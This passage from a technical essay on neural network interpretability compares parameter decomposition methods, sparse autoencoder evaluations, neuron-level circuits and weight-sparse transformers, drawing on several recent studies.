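Tests of parameter decomposition have mostly used networks that store features. Braun and colleagues introduced their 50-neuron network to test one such method, APD, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They report that APD found the known mechanisms, up to a small error, in that network and two others, including the storage network of Elhage and colleagues. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) added an identity matrix in the middle of the storage network. Its method, SPD, found one part for each feature and one for each dimension of the identity matrix, while APD failed. A third method, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), split a network with five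 features in two dimensions into five parts, but with a 19% reconstruction error.

APD and SPD give conflicting results for the output weights of the 50-neuron network. That network is a poor test for codewords, since its advantage comes from the mixing in its target. The network trained on the fourth power of the error is a better test because its codewords are known. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use it to test APD, SPD and other tools, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

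*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied a newer decomposition method, VPD, to a language model. For a given number of active parts, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did. This held under three ways of counting parts. The comparison isn't entirely even, because VPD learns from the whole model's output, while transcoders usually learn to imitate one layer at a time. The result also doesn't show that VPD's parts correspond to the model's real features.

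### Nearly random directions score almost as well

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much the usual evaluations reveal about real models. They gave each latent a random direction and let training move it only as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The other weights trained freely. They used activations from the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared these "soft-frozen" autoencoders with ordinary ones:

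| Evaluation | Ordinary | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions at predicting when a latent fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, for example, the researchers changed latents for "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

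The similarity limit of 0.8 lets a latent's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so even the best placed of the 73,728 latents could usually reach a similarity of only about 0.7 to a given feature's direction. An autoencoder can therefore score well on all four evaluations without having the right directions.

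Trained autoencoders may still find something real. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so learning the directions does help. They present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not of autoencoders as such, and they didn't test transcoders.

One could check more specifically for a pattern code by training an autoencoder on neuron activations. Each latent's weights should be concentrated on a few neurons, and the same groups of neurons should reappear after retraining. The transplant test could then show whether the model uses these groups.

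### Circuits traced directly in neurons

Some recent research looks for circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour, without using learned features. Arora and colleagues found such circuits for verb agreement in groups of MLP neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced agreement almost perfectly when the team fixed all other neurons at their average values. Fixing those 200 instead almost eliminated agreement. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller.

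Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse, partly because they used the MLP layer's output, after the output weights had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This result is expected if neurons are meaningful units, either individually or as members of codewords.

Small circuits can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed their cut-off. They picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

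The size of a circuit can also change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the neurons most responsible for agreement and concludes that their number falls. The decline isn't steady, however. In Pythia-1b, the count was 42 after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000, and 41 after 50,000. Of the 21 neurons, 18 were still in the final circuit.

Shilov and colleagues, who found the six-neuron group for "an", searched for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. Across ten million prompts, they linked neurons that influenced the same predictions more often than chance, and divided the resulting network into groups. They then tested on new prompts whether removing each group changed the prediction, and whether keeping the group while switching off nearly all other MLP neurons in the chosen layers preserved it. A group had to meet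 both conditions.

The search found thousands of groups, and 42% of those the team classified involved common phrases. One group promotes "each" only when the phrase "each other" is about to follow. Yet groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. They accounted for the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3% of prompts.

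Shilov and colleagues point out that the remaining prompts may still have small groups, despite the low coverage. They analyze only the last token, and their method assigns each neuron to one group at each of six levels of detail, so a neuron can belong to at most six candidate groups. In the toy network with known codewords, each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 groups. The method is therefore badly suited to finding a pattern code, even where the individual codewords are small.

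### Models trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this by limiting how many neurons could be active, in the extreme case to just one. This eliminated superposition but not polysemantic neurons. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict four equally likely next tokens, each signalled by its own feature. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Sharing the neuron gives better predictions even though its activation can't distinguish the two features.

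Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. The team measured the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

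In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces two signals. One is positive after either kind of mark, and the other is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to choose the closing one. The two signals form a small code, but each has a clear meaning, so this is composition rather than superposition.

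*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a similar example from a model trained on simple stories. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. When the researchers reversed and strengthened the activation of a neuron for hunger, that probability fell sharply and unrelated verbs became more likely.

These models show that training can produce readable circuits under suitable constraints. The larger circuits in the ordinary models suggest that ordinary models lack readable circuits, at least for these tasks. Gao and colleagues also found that sparser weights made the models less capable, and they had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will never match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, but they describe the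 results as preliminary.

### Are the groups small enough to list?

Some frequent behaviours, such as choosing a word after "an", do seem to be explainable by a small group of neurons. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models dedicate small groups of neurons to common computations that require precise answers, although such behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find. Other computations may be harder to explain neuron by neuron, as the attempt to do so for the recall of athletes' sports suggests.

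However, the list of codewords can be long even when each one involves only a few neurons. The toy network's codewords are short, but there are 100 of them for 50 neurons. In a language model with many more features than neurons, the codewords could be just as short and the list would still be too long to compile by hand. Whether early layers have that many features depends largely on phrases. Transcoders find many phrase features that no single neuron matches.
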